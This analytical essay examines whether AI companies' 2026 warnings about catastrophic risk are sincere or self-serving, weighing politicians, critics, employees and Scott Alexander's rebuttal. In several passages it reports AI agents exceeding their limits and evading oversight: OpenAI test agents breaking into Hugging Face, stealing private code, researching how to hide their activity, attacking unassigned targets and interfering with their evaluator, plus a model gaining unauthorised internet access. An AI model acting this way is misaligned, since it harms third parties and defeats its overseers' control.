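| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the danger a hoax |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model |

According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* (Dima, 2026), Google and Meta also reported that models under test had done things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. None of these incidents had caused major harm by December.

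### What each source added

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, although it had little to gain from publicity, since a break-in embarrasses any company that stores private code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. This sequence makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented the incident to advertise its models.

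In its own report, OpenAI admitted that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories and called the incident a "warning shot". In its defence, it stressed that the break-in had not affected its customers' data and that the test conditions differed from those of its normal products. Journalists could accept this account without trusting the company more. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but thought that real trust in OpenAI's people would be better.

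The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a contractor for Redwood Research, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that they spent six days at OpenAI. They found that more than 700 agents had taken part and had researched how to hide their activity. CNA's *Investigators say hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported that the number was new. The investigators' willingness to publish embarrassing details is some evidence of their independence, but they relied on OpenAI for access, and three people could check only part of what happened in six days.

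People with opposed views of the labs drew different conclusions from these facts. Amodei gave the break-in and AI's growing ability to help build its successors as his two main reasons for slowing down. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The technology writer Karl Bode, a harsh critic of the industry, agreed that automated hacking had become frighteningly fast and widespread. But his *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) described the agents as hacking software that did what its makers programmed it to do. To him, the incident showed that careless people run these companies.

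If the cause was negligence, the remedy is safer testing, whereas a loss of control would be a reason to slow the development of more capable models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the agents attacked systems they had not been told to target and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them, which fits poorly with Bode's description. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so negligence and unwanted behaviour could both have contributed.

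Coxon offered testimony about what people inside the labs believe, not a new test result. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Coxon had probably given up millions of dollars in equity. Coxon left before receiving any shares, so he lost an expected reward, not shares he already owned. That is still a lot of money to give up for a claim he doesn't believe. He also accused the labs of acting irresponsibly, so his resignation is unlikely to have been an advertisement for them.

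Bode instead emphasised that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, and argued that people like him lacked the experience to predict human extinction. Giving up money does not answer this objection, because it can show that someone is sincere but not that they are right. Readers could also agree with Coxon about the danger and still defend Anthropic, as Hubinger did.

### Politicians and the question of why companies want rules

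On 13 September, Trump complained that "very negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", ABC News reported. Vice President JD Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

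Senator Bernie Sanders drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. He stressed that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Faces 'AI Capitalism' Backlash After Dismissing Fears Over 'Killer' Tech* (2026). Sanders treated the warning as more credible because it went against the developers' interests, whereas Trump suspected that something else was going on because the warning seemed to harm the companies. Wood had predicted suspicion like Trump's when a claim is too far from what the listener already believes.

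Trump also compared the warnings to the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). The comparison suggests that he already had a schema for hoaxes and fitted the warnings into it, but critics suspected him of self-interest. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* pointed out that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle. Both explanations may be right, and his statements alone can't distinguish between them.

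On 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, where several companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He accepted this form of oversight but not the warnings behind it, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed at the same time never to "stifle" AI.

In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that lawmakers sometimes respond with too many rules, while many Democrats wanted stronger ones, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026). These positions largely match each side's earlier views on regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating leading labs. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the investigation is not evidence that the disclosure changed officials' minds.

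David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, shows how stable an opinion of a company can be. In May 2025, he said that some of Anthropic's concerns were legitimate but that the company exaggerated them and had an "agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He partly accepted the Mythos warning in April 2026, but this did not soften his view of the company's policy proposals. In August, after the break-in, he compared a proposed federal regulator to a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that issue driving licences. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the public alarm was a coordinated "psyop", according to Basu.

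### Critics, employees, investors and rivals

Suspicion of Amodei did not follow party lines closely. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, said he must be the most annoying chief executive in the country. Bode attacked the labs from the left, but The New Republic, also on the left, took the warnings from inside the industry seriously and was suspicious of Trump instead. People who disliked both the president and the AI companies had to decide which to distrust more.

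Some of the strongest criticism came from people who think AI is very dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and advised Coxon before his resignation, said the companies' statements would "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act, according to the Los Angeles Times. Kokotajlo distrusted the labs because he believed in the danger. Sacks also distrusted them, but his reason was that he thought they exaggerated it. A survey that measured only trust in Anthropic would put the two men in the same group.

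Employees had called for a slower pace before their chief executives did. In July, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to get involved, according to Financial Express. Amodei's essay two months later had a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The letter makes it less likely that Anthropic's management invented the idea for its share sale, since competitors' employees had no obvious reason to help with that. But the signatories may own shares in their employers, and a letter from staff can't show how dangerous future models will be.

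Investors reacted quickly, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. ABC News connected the US fall to fears of lower demand for chips and building materials. If investors had treated the warnings mainly as proof of AI's power, the shares might have risen. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares yet, so the fall shows only that a slowdown could hurt other companies in the industry, not how the warnings affected the labs' own value.

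Among rival executives, Sam Altman changed his position most clearly. In April he dismissed Anthropic's messaging about Mythos as "fear-based marketing". In September, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to give independent evaluators similar access to OpenAI, according to Outlook India. The incident may have changed his mind, or he may have seen an advantage in supporting rules that OpenAI could help write.

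Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs use to train models, said there had been too much alarm. Because each position fits the speaker's commercial interests in some way, their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

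### The "corporate plot" argument

Some critics think the labs warn about disaster because the warnings benefit them. In the most persuasive version of this argument, labs gain in three ways from talk of extinction, whatever their leaders believe. This version does not depend on a secret plan or on anyone lying.

The first gain from these warnings is a reputation for power, as Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). A customer may reason that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also answer emails. Investors deciding whether to pay a trillion-dollar price also need to believe that the product is extraordinary. Serazio thought the warnings helped sell the technology, "intentional or not".

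Focusing on a future catastrophe can also distract from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing dangers, such as the use of AI in military systems that already kill people. The labs may be more comfortable discussing extinction than surveillance or the environmental effects of data centres, because nobody can hold them responsible for a catastrophe that has not happened.

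A lab that helps to write the rules can shape them to its own advantage. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend all of its revenue. Exempting small companies would solve that problem, but a start-up would still face the full cost when it grew large enough to compete. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules suited to labs with many lawyers would let those labs shut out newcomers.

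A slowdown might also help whichever company is ahead. If Northgate leads its nearest rival by three months and the law makes both wait, Northgate keeps its lead and spends less to defend it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that in September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeated a joke that Amodei's essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". It also claimed that the proposed auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. That claim needs evidence about each auditor, but the general concern is reasonable, because Amodei himself suggested that METR could help vet his company.

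The three gains partly conflict. A lab that invites evaluators into its offices risks scrutiny of present harms, and it risks losing sales if it tells governments that they may need to block its powerful product. Critics also disagree about who benefits. Trump said that fear of AI helped China, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which gives the Global Times reading some basis, though people can find a hidden beneficiary for almost any proposal if they look for one.

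### Scott Alexander's reply

On 15 October, Alexander argued that the corporate plot stories were "clearly false". He said that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first claim, he cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He also named Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried, which suggests that running an AI company is not enough to make someone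 warn of extinction.

This evidence shows that the concern doesn't depend on the labs' marketing, but it doesn't quite show that independent experts are "just as concerned". The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction well below 10 per cent. The survey asked about a broader outcome, which may explain some of the difference, but experts clearly disagree about the size of the risk. Hinton is also an imperfect example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until 2023.

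Alexander's second claim is stronger. He found a record of Amodei discussing the dangers of superintelligence with other safety enthusiasts in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety as their number grew. Amodei's 2026 proposal therefore resembles one he supported before he had a company to promote.

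Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Amodei sincerely fears AI and that he only pretends to. If a sincere person is ten times as likely as a pretender to have discussed the danger in 2013, learning that Amodei did should raise the reader's belief in his sincerity from 50 to 91 per cent. But it should barely change their view of what his proposed law would do. A sincere person can still propose rules that favour his own company, and may find it easier to believe in rules that benefit him.

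A speaker's long-held beliefs can also weaken a warning, because listeners may suspect that those beliefs distort the speaker's view of the facts, which Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called a knowledge bias. Amodei's history makes him less likely to be lying about the danger, but someone who has worried about AI since 2013 may see each new incident as confirmation.

The record also varies between executives. Alexander quoted the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, a policy adviser whom Amodei hired at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley recalled proposing a coalition of labs to avoid a dangerous race, and said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise money and win. If Hedley remembered this accurately, Amodei's early sincerity is little evidence of the sincerity of other executives who later supported a slowdown.

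The claim that a plot would be foolish is harder to test. The warnings hurt Anthropic politically by provoking a president whose government was already in dispute with the company. Yet two months later Anthropic completed its record share sale, and nobody knows whether it would have raised more or less money if Amodei had said nothing. Companies also sometimes pursue foolish strategies, so proving that the plot made no commercial sense would not show that nobody had tried it.

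Alexander's evidence is strongest against people who think the labs are pretending. It is weaker against Karpf, who was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself. It also doesn't refute Serazio, who wrote that the risks and the rewards of a share sale could both be real. As with the Mythos warning, readers need separate evidence about the danger, the speaker's beliefs and the likely effects of the proposal.

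### After the share sale

Anthropic's share sale provided a rough test of the simplest plot theory, that Amodei had raised the alarm only to attract buyers. If that were true, he would have had less reason to continue after the sale. But on 30 November, 11 days after trading began, he published a second essay and announced costly measures.

Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called six weeks "very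 substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

These steps count against the idea that the warnings were only a campaign for the share sale. They are weaker evidence against a broader commercial motive, since a listed company still has reason to support its share price and influence laws. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, which would make up some of the lost time. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November anyway.

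*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A critic could say he was asking for a stricter rule than his own company followed. His defenders could answer that a lab acting alone would fall behind its rivals, whereas a law would delay them too.

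OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and it said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This was a striking position for Brockman if he had once been as focused on winning as Hedley remembered. Altman and Brockman also called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind faster ones. Such standards would protect OpenAI as well as the public.

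Google kept up its pace after Hassabis supported Amodei in September, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis may have been sincere but want a slowdown only if every lab takes part. Still, the releases show why an endorsement of someone else's essay is weaker evidence of a lab's intentions than a delay to its own model.

Concern seems to have grown inside the labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarised an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Anonymous sources may be unrepresentative, since worried people have more reason to speak to a journalist, but such sources gain less public credit from a warning than a chief executive does.

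The best-known critics barely changed their views. On 1 December, Hot Air told readers that however cynical they were, they were "not cynical enough", and treated the second essay as further evidence of Anthropic's plan to control its regulators. Le Pogam objected that Amodei had discussed how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. This objection raises a serious question about the proposed law that a longer delay at Anthropic would not resolve.

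From the opposite side, thezvi agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful companies could reduce the risk, but considered Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He acknowledged that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests. The six-week delay did not satisfy him, though it was longer than the simplest version of the plot theory would predict. In January, independent evaluators could add better evidence by checking whether Anthropic meets its own safety conditions before training begins.
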